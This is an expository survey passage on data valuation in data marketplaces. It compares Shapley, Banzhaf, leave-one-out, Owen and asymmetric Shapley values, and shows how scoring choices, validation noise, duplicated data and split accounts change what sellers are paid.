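Researchers haven't agreed on how to score an empty dataset. Wang and Jia's corrected nearest-neighbour score treats it as a random guess, but *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) still assigns it 0 under a similar score.

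The same problem arises for any combination of sellers that could not occur in practice. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) simulates a market with two contributors of raw data, a deduplication service and a redundant bundle of data. Some combinations make no sense because they include a later step in the pipeline without the steps it depends on. Four ways of scoring these combinations gave the redundant bundle average Shapley values of 0.144, 0.105, 0 and −0.085. The proposed alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, gave it 0 every time because it uses only combinations that the pipeline supports.

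### Three sources of ambiguity

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes three choices that can greatly alter the values without changing the buyer's finished model.

A training procedure that works on 1,000 records may be undefined on 50. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a linear regression with 100 input columns, which has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The Shapley formula still requires a score for every set that small. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression, which does have one, or could treat so little data as useless and give it the no-data score. OpenDataVal, a software package for comparing valuation methods, ignores sets of fewer than five records by default, whatever the model or dataset.

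Suppose the factory's marketplace gives each seller's data, when used alone, the no-data score of 0, on the grounds that one seller's data is never enough to train a usable model. R's Shapley value then rises from 0.073 to 0.34 while P's and Q's each fall to 0.31, which moves R from last place to first.

**Rescaled scores.** Any strictly increasing transformation of a score ranks models in the same order, so the buyer chooses the same model. In regression, for example, analysts use both the mean squared error and its square root. For the factory, one could replace accuracy with the number of correct answers per mistake. An accuracy of 0.10 becomes 0.11, 0.90 becomes 9 and 0.96 becomes 24. The step from 0.90 to 0.96 now counts for much more, and the Shapley values are 6.98 each for P and Q and 10.04 for R, which gives R a 42% share.

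**The cost of errors.** Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit:

net benefit = true-positive rate − [p / (1 − p)] × false-positive rate

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the penalty on false positives from 1 to 1.5. Choosing p therefore amounts to choosing class weights, and buyers rarely know their costs precisely enough to rule out either value of p.

### Gameable valuations

The person who calculates the values could exploit this freedom. Diehl and Wilson call a valuation gameable if that person can feasibly find, within a set of candidate utility functions, the one that most favours a chosen group of records. The search is feasible if the number of scores it needs, beyond those used to calculate the values, grows at most polynomially with the number of records, N, whereas calculating exact values requires 2ᴺ scores. When the values are estimates, the search must come within ε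 of the best possible result with probability 1 − δ, using a number of scores that is polynomial in N and proportional to log(1/δ)/ε².

A manipulator with a short list of candidate scores can easily calculate the values under each and keep the best. There can be an enormous number of possible rules for scoring small sets, but a semivalue adds up contributions separately for each set size, so the manipulator can store the average scores for each size and substitute the no-data score below any threshold without training another model. The best penalty for errors is even easier to find. A group's total value changes linearly with p/(1 − p), so the most favourable setting is always at one end of the permitted range.

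A marketplace that owned part of R could argue that single sellers can't produce a usable model, and one that owned part of P could argue that the score for having no data should be 0.50. Both arguments sound reasonable, so a seller would find it hard to prove that the marketplace acted in bad faith.

### How far values move

Diehl and Wilson ran tests on three classification and two regression datasets, changing one choice at a time. They replaced the score of any set below a size threshold with the no-data score, trying thresholds up to 10% of the dataset. For regression they switched between mean squared error and its square root, and for classification they moved p from 0.5 to 0.6 in 100 steps. They then scaled the Shapley values so that the average record received one unit.

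In the credit dataset, the small-set rule alone could change the median record's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some records' payouts by up to 15 times the average. These figures compare the best and worst rule for each record, so a typical change of rule would matter less. The average payout can also be close to zero, because large positive and negative values nearly cancel when the finished model is only slightly better than no data. In the factory with a no-data score of 0.90, the average payout is 0.02, and P's value of 0.143 is about seven times that.

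Rankings avoid this problem with units, but they changed too. Under a rule that drops the lowest-valued 10% of records, between 2% and 5% of all records switched between being kept and being dropped, across all the datasets and all three kinds of change. In a dataset of 1,000 records, the rule drops 100, and the choice of utility function determines whether 20 to 50 records are kept or dropped. Diehl and Wilson also drew random groups containing 10% of the records and found that the gains and losses within a group did not simply cancel out. A manipulator could therefore favour a whole seller or a demographic group.

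Well-intentioned analysts also change the small-set rule, because small sets can inflate the values of harmful records. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, studied 10,000 records from SST-2, a standard text dataset. Only 1,452 had negative nearest-neighbour Shapley values, and removing them raised accuracy from 0.727 to 0.816. Another 4,548 had positive values but came from batches that also made the model worse. Removing these as well raised accuracy to 0.898. They then counted only contributions to sets above a minimum size, which gave most of the harmful records values of zero or below. This may well be an improvement, but it also shows that a record's value can change sign when the analyst changes the minimum size.

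### Which changes leave-one-out and Banzhaf resist

Leave-one-out never uses small sets, so R's value stays at 0.06 whatever score the market assigns to having no data or only one seller's data. One seller has a higher leave-one-out value than another exactly when the model scores lower without the first seller's data than without the second's. Any increasing transformation of the score therefore preserves the ranking, though it can change the sizes of the values. But the ranking can change if the buyer changes the test set or the cost of errors.

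When there are many records, changing the scores of small sets has little effect on Banzhaf values, because Banzhaf gives those sets little weight. With 1,000 records, Shapley gives a tenth of its weight to contributions to sets of fewer than 100, while Banzhaf gives them almost none. With only three sellers, Banzhaf is less stable because most of its weight is on contributions to sets of one seller or none. Scoring single sellers at 0 raises R's Banzhaf value from 0.07 to 0.495, ahead of P's 0.465.

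Banzhaf has no similar protection against rescaling or changes in the penalty for errors. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, its rankings were about as unstable as Shapley's under both. The Banzhaf ranking in the factory also reverses when the score is correct answers per mistake, with R at 11.3 and P and Q at 8.2 each.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared several common scores for classifiers in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*. These included F1, which combines recall on the class of interest with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and log-loss, which measures how well the model's predicted probabilities match the true labels. They valued 100 training records per dataset with a logistic regression and used the same random orders for every score, so that sampling could not explain the differences. The table shows the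 rank correlation between the records' values under accuracy and under each other score, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Dataset | Shapley, F1 | Banzhaf, F1 | Shapley, log-loss | Banzhaf, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
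| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of nearly three quarters of all pairs of records under Shapley, but only about 7% under Banzhaf. Banzhaf was steadier than Shapley on seven of the eight datasets tested with F1, all but Pol. With log-loss, it was often less steady.

Tamine and colleagues explain Banzhaf's advantage geometrically. Accuracy, F1 and similar scores depend on the share of examples that are true positives and the share that the model labels positive. Each record has a value for each of these two quantities, which places it on a plane. Each score corresponds approximately to a direction on that plane and ranks the records by how far they lie in that direction. If the records lie close to one line through the origin, the direction can turn a long way before many of them swap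 ranks. Banzhaf tends to produce such a line because it emphasises medium-sized sets, where the two quantities often rise and fall together.

The low Shapley correlations are still odd because Tamine and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that every model would label the same share of examples positive. If that share were constant on the test set, accuracy and F1 would both rise linearly with the number of true positives and would rank the records identically. The share must therefore have varied between models. It probably varied most when training sets were small, which would explain why the correlations were lower for Shapley than for Banzhaf.

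Changing the learning algorithm had a smaller effect than changing the score. On four datasets, the correlation between rankings from a logistic regression and those from a small neural network ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

### Noise in the validation set

The same valuation formula can give different values when the validation examples change. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the validation inputs, as a buyer might do to protect confidential records. They did not change the labels or the training data. They calculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values, using five neighbours, on an artificial two-class dataset and six real ones.

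As the noise increased, the values moved towards zero. Their average and spread fell, and fewer records had positive values. Some of this follows from efficiency, since the average value must fall if noise makes the validation examples harder to classify.

The rest comes from changes in which training records are nearest. In the earlier example with one neighbour, the three records had labels that were right, wrong and right, from nearest to farthest, and their values were 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If noise moves the validation machine slightly and the first two records swap places, the record that was nearest falls from 5/6 to 1/3 and the one with the wrong label falls from −1/6 to −2/3, even though neither record has changed.

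The effect of noise on values depends on whether a validation example lies near the boundary between classes. Shen and colleagues identified boundary examples by how mixed the labels of their five nearest training records were. Noise pulled the values sharply towards zero when they validated on a single boundary example, but hardly changed the spread when the single example was far from the boundary. They then validated on pairs of examples and counted how many training records lost a positive value. About 700 lost one when neither example was near the boundary, compared with about 500 and 300 for the two kinds of pair that included a boundary example. A buyer who tests mostly on borderline machines would therefore see a different distortion from one who tests on clear cases.

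These measurements describe the whole distribution of values, so they don't show how much one seller gains at another's expense. If every value halved, for example, each seller's share would stay the same. Shares change when noise affects some sellers' records more than others', which seems likely if one seller specialises in borderline cases.

Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values from boundary and non-boundary examples separately, then shifts them to restore the original share of positive values. The correction brought the distributions of values much closer to those from clean data on all seven datasets. But it uses the clean values to set the scales and the shift, and a marketplace that had those values would not need the correction.

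The size of the validation set also matters. *CAVA* (2026) tests two methods for handling wrongly labelled images, TW-LAVA and CAVA. Reducing the validation set from 2,000 images to 200 lowered the final model's accuracy on two datasets by 3.8 and 6.7 percentage points with TW-LAVA, but by no more than 0.2 and 2.1 points with CAVA. CAVA needs only enough validation images to locate each class, so a marketplace with little test data has a reason to prefer it or similar methods.

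### Who sets the score, and who can see it

One reply is that a buyer's score should reflect the buyer's needs. Agarwal and colleagues build their market on this idea and measure accuracy on each buyer's own test data.

This works well for the cost of errors, because the factory owner knows better than anyone what a missed fault costs and can choose p accordingly. It also deals with rescaling if the owner can say how much money each level of accuracy is worth. It works less well for small sets. The owner can put a price on accuracies of 0.90 and 0.96, but would never use a model trained only on R's records, which arguably supports discarding that model. For a random set of 40 records, though, the owner has no real decision on which to base a value, and the Shapley formula still requires one.

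The reply also assumes that the buyer sets the score. A buyer who pays a fixed total may not care how the sellers divide it, and might leave the details to a marketplace that does care. If the buyer has a stake in one of the sellers, the buyer's stated needs are no longer a neutral guide to choosing the score. Letting the sellers agree on the score might be fairer, but Amiri and colleagues warn that a validation set acceptable to everyone may not exist.

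Sellers who see only the final values can't work out how the marketplace scored their data. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example with three sellers and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each seller covers a different source. In the second, the first two sellers both cover the same two sources and the third covers the remaining one. Every seller has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but the first and third sellers' data together score 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. They also prove that any list of Shapley values is compatible with either of two datasets being the better one. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* objects that real utility functions aren't arbitrary, because they come from particular data and models. That limits how often such cases arise, but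 a seller who can't see the data or the model can't check whether theirs is one of them.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) argues that once sellers can fully observe a valuation function, they will adjust their data to maximise the value it assigns. It proposes making that value depend on something sellers don't know, such as a held-out validation set.

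A marketplace could publish its scoring rule, including the class weights, the no-data score, the treatment of small sets and the learning algorithm, while keeping the test records hidden. It would have to fix both the rule and the records before the sellers arrive, so that no one could choose them after seeing who benefits. *PrivaDE* (2025) describes part of a method for this, in which authorities check the data and the model, then record cryptographic commitments to both on a blockchain. A marketplace could commit to its test set and scoring rule in the same way. It could also publish each seller's value under several defensible rules. R's values would range from −0.227 to 0.34 on the accuracy scale alone, and a seller offered payment at the bottom of that range would have good grounds to question it.

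## Valuing data that several owners supply together

A marketplace that has fixed its scoring rule still has to decide who counts as a contributor. This is simple in the three-seller market, where every record has one owner and every owner sells alone, but harder in other purchases. Several hospitals may each hold complete patient records, which a buyer pools to train one model. A shop may have a list of what each customer bought, and another firm a list of who makes each product, and the buyer can use neither until someone joins them. A factory may supply raw sensor readings that another firm cleans, labels or augments with altered copies. The Shapley formula can be used in all of these cases, but the sensible way to apply it differs.

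### Records or owners as players

When owners pool complete records, a marketplace can value each record and add up the results, or it can treat each owner as one player. The two methods can give very different values. Suppose P has 890 records of normal machines, Q has another 10, and R has 100 records of faulty machines. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model learns all it can about a class from one record of that class.

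| Method | P (890 records) | Q (10 records) | R (100 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of record values | 0.886 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Owner as one player | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 |

When records are the players, they arrive one at a time in a mixed order, and the first normal record almost always belongs to P. But if the owners are the players, each owner's records arrive together, and Q's are as likely to come first as P's.

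The better choice depends on whether the buyer can pick out individual records. A buyer who can needs record values. If Q will only sell all ten records or none, the buyer needs the owner's value, which measures what the ten do together. P may have spent more to gather 890 records than Q spent on ten, but under this assumption 889 of P's records were unnecessary. With a real model, the extra records would usually improve accuracy a little, so P's data would be worth more than Q's. Treating owners as players also rewards an owner who enters under several names, which a method called Faithful Group Shapley tries to prevent.

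### Owen values

An Owen value is a record's value when records arrive in blocks. Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, uses it to work out a "data dividend", a share of profits that a company would pay to the people or organisations whose data it uses. The calculation puts the groups in a random order, puts the records within each group in a random order, and credits each record with the change in score when it arrives. The average over all such orders is

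Owen value of i = average of [U(earlier groups, earlier records in i's group, and i) − U(earlier groups and earlier records in i's group)]

Within one order, the credits of a group's records add up to the change the whole group makes. So the Owen values of an owner's records add up to the owner's Shapley value when each owner is treated as a single player. In the example, Q's ten records get 0.044 each and P's 890 get 0.0005 each.

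Bax illustrates the idea with a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle that is worth nothing until it is complete. One person has assembled a region of 90 pieces and another a region of 10. Each piece has the same Shapley value, so the first person gets 90% of the total. With Owen values, each region is equally likely to arrive last and complete the puzzle, so each person gets half.

The same method works when the members of a group are owners instead of records. Suppose P and Q agree to sell only through a joint agency, and the buyer has no use for a model trained on only one class. When the owners sold separately to this buyer, P and Q had Shapley values of 0.16 each and R had 0.64. As a group, P and Q are as indispensable as R, so the group and R each get 0.48, and P and Q have Owen values of 0.24 each. Joining raises their values by half and lowers R's. Under plain accuracy, joining would slightly reduce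 P's and Q's values, from 0.443 to 0.44 each, because R would then arrive first in half of the orders instead of a third.

Owen values seem to need even more model training than Shapley values, but Bax gives a fast method for models that decide by counting votes, such as nearest neighbours. For one validation example with two possible labels, all that matters is how many earlier records have the right label and how many have the wrong one. The method considers the other groups one at a time. It keeps a table of the probability p(j, s, a, b) that s of the first j groups come before the owner's group and bring a right labels and b wrong ones:

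p(j, s, a, b) = [s / (j+1)] · p(j−1, s−1, a − aⱼ, b − bⱼ) + [(j−s) / (j+1)] · p(j−1, s, a, b)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are group j's own counts. (Bax prints s + 1 instead of s in the first fraction. With one other group, the probabilities would then add up to 1.5.) The number of steps is polynomial in the number of records, although the number of orders is far larger.

### What happens as more owners enter

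An owner's value usually falls when competitors arrive. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast. They keep one owner's dataset fixed and add other owners at random from a common population. With I owners in total, the fixed owner's Shapley value is approximately

(nᵢ / n̄) · cᵢ · [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I−1)] / I

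Here nᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The term cᵢ measures how the owner's data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the score:

cᵢ = (gradient of the score at μ*) · (μᵢ − μ*)

where μᵢ is the average of the owner's records, described as lists of features, and μ* is the average record in the whole population.

The formula is derived from what the owner adds to a group of k others. The group's pool has about k·n̄ records, so adding the owner's nᵢ records shifts the pool's average about nᵢ/(k·n̄) of the way towards the owner's data. The score changes by that fraction times cᵢ. The Shapley value gives every group size the same weight, and averaging over the sizes produces the sum in brackets.

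That sum grows like the logarithm of I, so the value falls slightly more slowly than 1/I. The last factor is 0.283 with 10 owners, 0.052 with 100 and 0.0075 with 1,000. Going from 100 owners to 1,000 therefore divides the value by about seven.

An owner whose data matches the population average has a cᵢ of zero, and the value of that data falls at least as fast as 1/I, like the shares of the 20 interchangeable sellers described earlier. By definition, cᵢ weighted by dataset size averages zero across the population. In a large market, the gains of owners who benefit from being different are therefore offset by other owners' negative values of the same order. A marketplace that raises negative values to zero would have to get the money to do so from someone.

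Smaller values also need more precise estimates, as was true for individual records. With I owners, a worst-case bound requires the number of random orders to grow faster than I²/(log I)² for the relative error to keep shrinking. Going from 100 owners to 1,000 increases that quantity by a factor of about 44.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The other owners' datasets must be independent, which rules out copying. The score must change smoothly and depend only on the mix of data, so doubling every dataset would leave it the same. Real classifiers, however, usually improve with more data. Tamine and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions exclude scores that depend on a complex training procedure. Their experiment used up to 3,500 simulated owners and a score that meets the assumptions. The values from three estimators moved closer to the formula's as the market grew, but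 computing exact values was infeasible, so nobody has checked the formula directly at that scale.

### Five sellers of census records

Xiao and colleagues simulated a market with five sellers, which gives a small test of what makes one owner's data worth more than another's. The records came from a census, and the model predicted who has a high income. The table gives each seller's leave-one-out value, which is how much balanced accuracy drops when that seller's data is left out.

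| Seller | Records | High-income share | High-income records | Drop (points) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2,000 | 33.1% | 662 | 1.42 | 0.23 |
| p2 | 2,100 | 41.8% | 878 | 1.61 | 0.26 |
| p3 | 1,950 | 25.6% | 499 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| p4 | 2,000 | 30.2% | 604 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| p5 | 1,950 | 36.7% | 716 | 1.18 | 0.17 |

(The last column gives each seller's share of the total by Monte Carlo Shapley.)

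Sellers with more high-income records tend to matter more. The correlation between the high-income share and the drop is 0.89, and the two rankings are the same except that p1 and p5 swap places. This makes sense under balanced accuracy, which gives half the weight to high-income people although they make up only a third of the records.

The sellers' datasets also differ in size, and the largest has the highest share of high-income records. But p2's dataset is only 8% larger than p3's, while p2's drop is more than twice as big, so size can't explain much of the gap. Size doesn't easily explain p1's lead over p5 either. p1 has 50 more records in total but 54 fewer high-income ones. The sellers also differ in age, sex and education, and Xiao and colleagues attribute p2's success to its mix of young, well-educated, high-income people. Five sellers are too few to separate these effects, and a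 difference of 0.24 points may be partly due to chance.

The test is weaker evidence about which valuation method is best. Xiao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the drops and the shares from an existing method, Group Shapley, but the shares they print give 0.93. For HCDV, they report 0.94, but the printed shares give 0.99. Counting each seller's high-income records, which requires no training, gives 0.91, nearly as high as Group Shapley's 0.93.

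### Why one owner gets more than another

p5 could reasonably ask why p1 is worth more, and the Shapley values alone don't provide a reason. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, propose to answer with a transfer. If owner A has a higher value than owner B, they look for the smallest set of A's records that would reverse the ranking if B had them instead. If the set is small, A's lead depends on a few powerful records. If it is large, A's data is better across the board. They compare this to asking whether a sports team wins because of one star or because the whole side is better.

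Such a set always exists provided that more data never lowers the score, because transferring everything leaves A with nothing. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Si and Pei therefore move one record at a time, each time choosing the one they estimate will change the gap most. They also estimate the gap directly instead of subtracting one noisy value from another:

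value of A − value of B = Σ [U(S with A) − U(S with B)] / [(|S|+1) · C(n−1, |S|+1)]

where the sum covers every set S that contains neither owner. For P and R in the original three-seller market, S is either empty or just Q, and both have a weight of one half. The gap is (0.90 − 0.10)/2 + (0.90 − 0.96)/2 = 0.37, which matches 0.443 − 0.073.

If one record per class is enough to train the model, moving a single normal record from P to R reverses the ranking. R could then produce the full 0.96 alone, so its value would rise to 0.36 and P's would fall to 0.30. The explanation helps R by showing that its value is low because it has no normal records, not because the records it has are faulty. Any of P's 450 records would work equally well, so a marketplace shouldn't present the chosen one as special. Calculating the explanation requires access to both owners' data, and showing it to R would reveal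 some of P's data.

### Records that need several owners

A different problem arises when no single owner has a complete record. Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022) give an example in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*. Owner 1 has the pair (a, b), and owners 2 and 3 both have the pair (b, c). The buyer wants (a, b, c) and will pay 1 for it. For instance, a could be a customer, b a product the customer bought and c the company that makes it.

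Owner 1 completes the record in every order in which at least one of the others has already arrived. Owner 1 comes after owner 2 in half of all orders, after owner 3 in half, and after both in a third. Subtracting the overlap gives

value of owner 1 = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3

Owner 2 completes the record only when arriving after owner 1 and before owner 3, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Owner 3 completes it only when arriving after owner 1 and before owner 2, which also happens in one order, so owners 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. The shares are the same as in the factory when the buyer needs both classes, with R in the place of owner 1.

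Dividing the money equally among the three owners doesn't give the Shapley values, because owner 1 is indispensable and the other two are interchangeable. Splitting the money equally between the two possible combinations, and then equally within each, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is closer but still gives owner 1 too little. A marketplace could defend either division as simple, but neither satisfies Shapley's axioms.

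Luo and colleagues found short formulas for two common cases. If m owners each have the complete record, each gets 1/m of its worth. If there is exactly one combination of m owners who can produce the record together, and k other owners each have it complete, then

each member of the combination gets 1 / [(m+k) · C(m+k−1, m−1)]

and the k owners share the rest equally. With two owners in the combination and one who has the complete record, the formula gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. These are the same numbers as before, but here the owner with 2/3 can do without the others.

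The formulas fail when two or more combinations could produce the same record, so they don't apply to the example with (a, b) and (b, c), where owner 1 can combine with either of the others. Such cases require counting orders and subtracting overlaps, as above, and the work can double with each additional combination. The general problem is NP-hard, but most records have few possible sources, so exact values are often practical. Combinations with an unnecessary member need to be removed before the calculation, or that member may appear to deserve a share.

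Luo and colleagues value a whole dataset by adding up the values of its records. Suppose owner 1 needs another owner's data to complete each of 1,000 records. Only owner 2 can supply it for 800 of them, and either owner 2 or owner 3 can for the other 200. If each completed record is worth 1, owner 1 gets 400 + 133 = 533, owner 2 gets 400 + 33 = 433 and owner 3 gets 33.

Adding up the values of individual records is correct only if each record's worth is independent of the others. This assumption is reasonable for a list of sales contacts, and some data vendors charge by the record, but it is poor for training data, where the ten-thousandth similar record may add almost nothing. A buyer who wants a model would have to combine the data each set of owners can supply, train a model on each combination, and use the accuracies in the ordinary owner-level formula.

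### Originals and the people who improve them

Owners whose data is joined need each other, but when one firm processes another's data, only the processor depends on the other firm. Suppose a firm T sells an exact copy of R's records. R and T now contribute the same to every set of other data, so Shapley's symmetry axiom gives them equal values. Each gets 0.04, although R was worth 0.073 before T arrived and T has added nothing.

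Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, propose relaxing symmetry. They put contributors into groups in a fixed sequence, with originals before anything made from them. Members of the same group arrive in random order, but a later group never arrives before an earlier one. The value is the average contribution over the orders that remain:

total value of group q = U(groups 1 to q) − U(groups 1 to q−1)

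The ordinary Shapley formula divides the group's total among its members, treating all the earlier groups' data as already present. Efficiency and linearity still hold, and anyone who adds nothing in any permitted order gets zero. Symmetry applies only between members of the same group. With P, Q and R in the first group and T in the second, R keeps its 0.073 and T gets nothing.

The method can also pay processors more than ordinary Shapley does. *Rethinking Data Value*, the later version of the paper, gives the example of a firm that checks labels. If a dataset scores 0.80 as delivered and 0.90 after the check, Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the owner 0.80 and the checker 0.10. Ordinary Shapley also needs a score for checking labels without any data. If that score is 0, the owner gets 0.85 and the checker 0.05, because the checker comes before the data in half of the orders and adds nothing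 in those.

*Rethinking Data Value* shows both effects in simulations. In 100 artificial markets, adding one set of copies halved the original sellers' ordinary Shapley values, and adding a second reduced them to a third of their original level. When a processor instead created extra examples of the rarer class, the model improved, but ordinary Shapley assigned most of the credit to the original data and almost none to the new examples. In a market for images of handwritten digits, a firm that removed duplicates and conflicting labels also got almost no credit. Asymmetric Data Shapley credited both processors with the full improvement they made. It is designed to do this, so the results illustrate how the rule works but don't test whether it is fair.

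A more independent test compared methods for choosing which augmented examples a buyer should add to originals it already owns. Across 100 markets for each of three datasets, the examples that asymmetric Data Shapley ranked highest generally improved accuracy more than those chosen by ordinary Shapley or leave-one-out. Ordinary Shapley gives an altered image credit for information already in the original, while the asymmetric version measures what the image adds to the originals the buyer has.

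### Should it pay to come first?

The case for putting originals first is strongest when the later data could not exist without them. A firm that copies or rotates someone else's images depends on that person's work, but not the other way around. Paying the firm only for the improvement its data adds discourages low-effort copying and protects the income of people who gather new data. Putting originals first also removes the need to score impossible combinations, such as copies without their originals.

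Arriving first is a much weaker reason for more credit when the owners worked independently. Suppose P and Q gathered their records separately and P uploaded its records a day earlier. If each seller forms its own group, in the order P, Q, R, then P gets 0.90, Q gets 0 and R gets 0.06, even though Q copied nothing and its data is just as good as P's. *Rethinking Data Value* recommends ordinary Shapley when nothing in the production process puts one contributor before another, and on that advice P and Q belong in the same group.

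It is less clear how owners should be paid when a model is trained in stages. If a model learns from one dataset and later from an identical one, the first might add five points and the second only one. Asymmetric Data Shapley values them at five and one. Ordinary Shapley would value them at three each if the second dataset would also have added five points to the untrained model. The asymmetric values describe what happened in training, but the buyer may have chosen the order for its own convenience. Zheng and colleagues also apply the method to road-traffic data that arrives monthly, crediting August's records only with what they add to July's. That helps someone deciding whether to update a model, but it seems harsh as a payment rule for an owner who could not have supplied August's traffic data in July.

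Coming first isn't always an advantage, either. For two groups A and B that arrive one after the other, the gain from being first is

U(A) + U(B) − U(neither) − U(both)

where each score includes whatever data arrived before them. For P and Q, starting from nothing, this is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0 − 0.90 = 0.90, so P and Q would race to be first. The sign changes when the groups need each other. If unlabelled sensor readings are useless until someone labels them, and the labelled data scores 0.90, the gain from being first is −0.90. The owner of the readings gets nothing and the labeller gets everything. A rule meant to protect originators therefore fails them completely in one of the most common kinds of data processing. It resembles a problem that Bax describes with the jigsaw: if only the last piece earns money, everyone hides a piece and waits.

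The method also relies on records of who did what and when. *Rethinking Data Value* acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent people from falsifying timestamps or histories, or from redrawing the boundaries between contributions. When the order is uncertain, the paper suggests reporting a range. Suppose P and Q accuse each other of copying, and the probability that P came first is between 50% and 80% based on the evidence. P's value is then between 0.45 and 0.72. Better evidence narrows the range but costs money to obtain.

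A marketplace could put the owner of the readings and the labeller in one group, where they would split the 0.90 equally. The general version of the method that Zheng and colleagues describe also allows unequal weights within a group. If the owner of the readings had a weight of 3 and the labeller a weight of 1, they would get 0.675 and 0.225. The data don't determine those weights, so the two parties would have to agree on them before the work begins.

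## Copying data or splitting accounts to raise a payment

A marketplace's choice of score can favour a seller, but owners can also raise the value assigned to their data by submitting it twice or dividing it between several accounts. This doesn't improve the buyer's model. Both tricks are cheap if a new account costs little to open.

### Copying one's own data

Suppose Q in the three-seller market is really P under another name, and Q's records are copies of P's. If the owner had entered only once, there would have been two sellers, each arriving first in half of the orders:

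honest value of P = (0.90 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.88

With two accounts, the owner gets 0.443 for each, or 0.887 in total. Under balanced accuracy, the owner's total rises from 0.44 to 0.46. R loses what the owner gains, although R's data is as useful as before.

These gains are small because nobody else sells records of normal machines. The owner gains much more at the expense of a competitor. Suppose Q is an honest, separate company and P opens extra accounts that hold copies of P's records.

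| P's accounts | P's total | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.297 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.082 | 0.063 |

Agarwal and colleagues give the simplest version of the problem. Two sellers with identical data each get half of the payment, but if one of them also sells a copy of its data, it gets two thirds.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this happens whenever two assumptions hold. The first is that a seller's data adds less to a larger set than to any smaller set inside it. The second is that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. Under these assumptions, an extra copy never lowers the owner's Shapley total. The first copy raises the total most, and as more are added, the total approaches the score of the owner's data alone, which is 0.90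 for P.

Copying raises the payment by shifting weight towards small sets. After one copy, the Shapley weights for sets of zero, one and two others change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. P's average contributions to these sets are 0.90, 0.43 and 0, so the total is 0.45 + 0.143 = 0.593, as in the table.

### Splitting data without copying it

An owner can also gain by splitting a dataset into parts that the buyer needs together. Suppose the data of owners A and B is worth 0 separately and 1 together, so each owner has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts, A₁ and A₂, and the buyer needs both as well as B's data. Whichever of the three arrives last adds the full value of 1, and each is last in a third of the possible orders. Each account therefore gets 1/3, which raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3.

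An owner of two rare classes is often in this position. Suppose R's records cover overheating motors and worn bearings, and the factory can only use a model that recognises both faults and normal machines. If R registers the motor and bearing records as two separate sellers, R's total rises from 0.64 to 0.80, and P and Q each fall from 0.16 to 0.08.

The general formula applies to n owners who are all indispensable. Each gets 1/n. If one of them splits its data into k indispensable parts, there are n + k − 1 accounts and the owner holds k of them, so its total changes by a factor of

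[k / (n + k − 1)] ÷ (1/n) = nk / (n + k − 1)

This is above 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out that charging for each account would limit the number of splits. With two owners, the second account adds 0.167 to A's total, the third 0.083, the fourth 0.05 and the fifth 0.033. If each extra account cost 0.04, A would stop at four accounts.

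### The impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can have both of these properties:

1. It pays every account exactly its Shapley value in the market as reported.
2. No owner can gain by replacing one account with several.

The proof uses the example of A and B. By the first property, the rule pays A 1/2 when A has one account. With three indispensable accounts, the rule must pay each 1/3. If A owns two of them, A gets 2/3, which violates the second property. The theorem holds even if more data never lowers the score and every score is 0 or 1.

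The first property already fixes every payment, so the theorem in effect shows that the Shapley value of accounts is vulnerable to false-name splits. It is vulnerable because a marketplace can't tell whether three accounts belong to three owners or two. Three honest owners should get 1/3 each and two should get 1/2 each, but the data looks the same in both cases. A marketplace that knows who owns each account can instead treat each owner as one player.

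### What Banzhaf does instead

In the market of A and B, however, A cannot raise its total by splitting its account if payments are raw Banzhaf values, before any rescaling. An account contributes only when all the others are present. If A has k accounts and B has one, that happens in one of the 2ᵏ possible sets of other accounts, so A's total is k/2ᵏ. This is 1/2 with one or two accounts, 3/8 with three and 1/4 with four.

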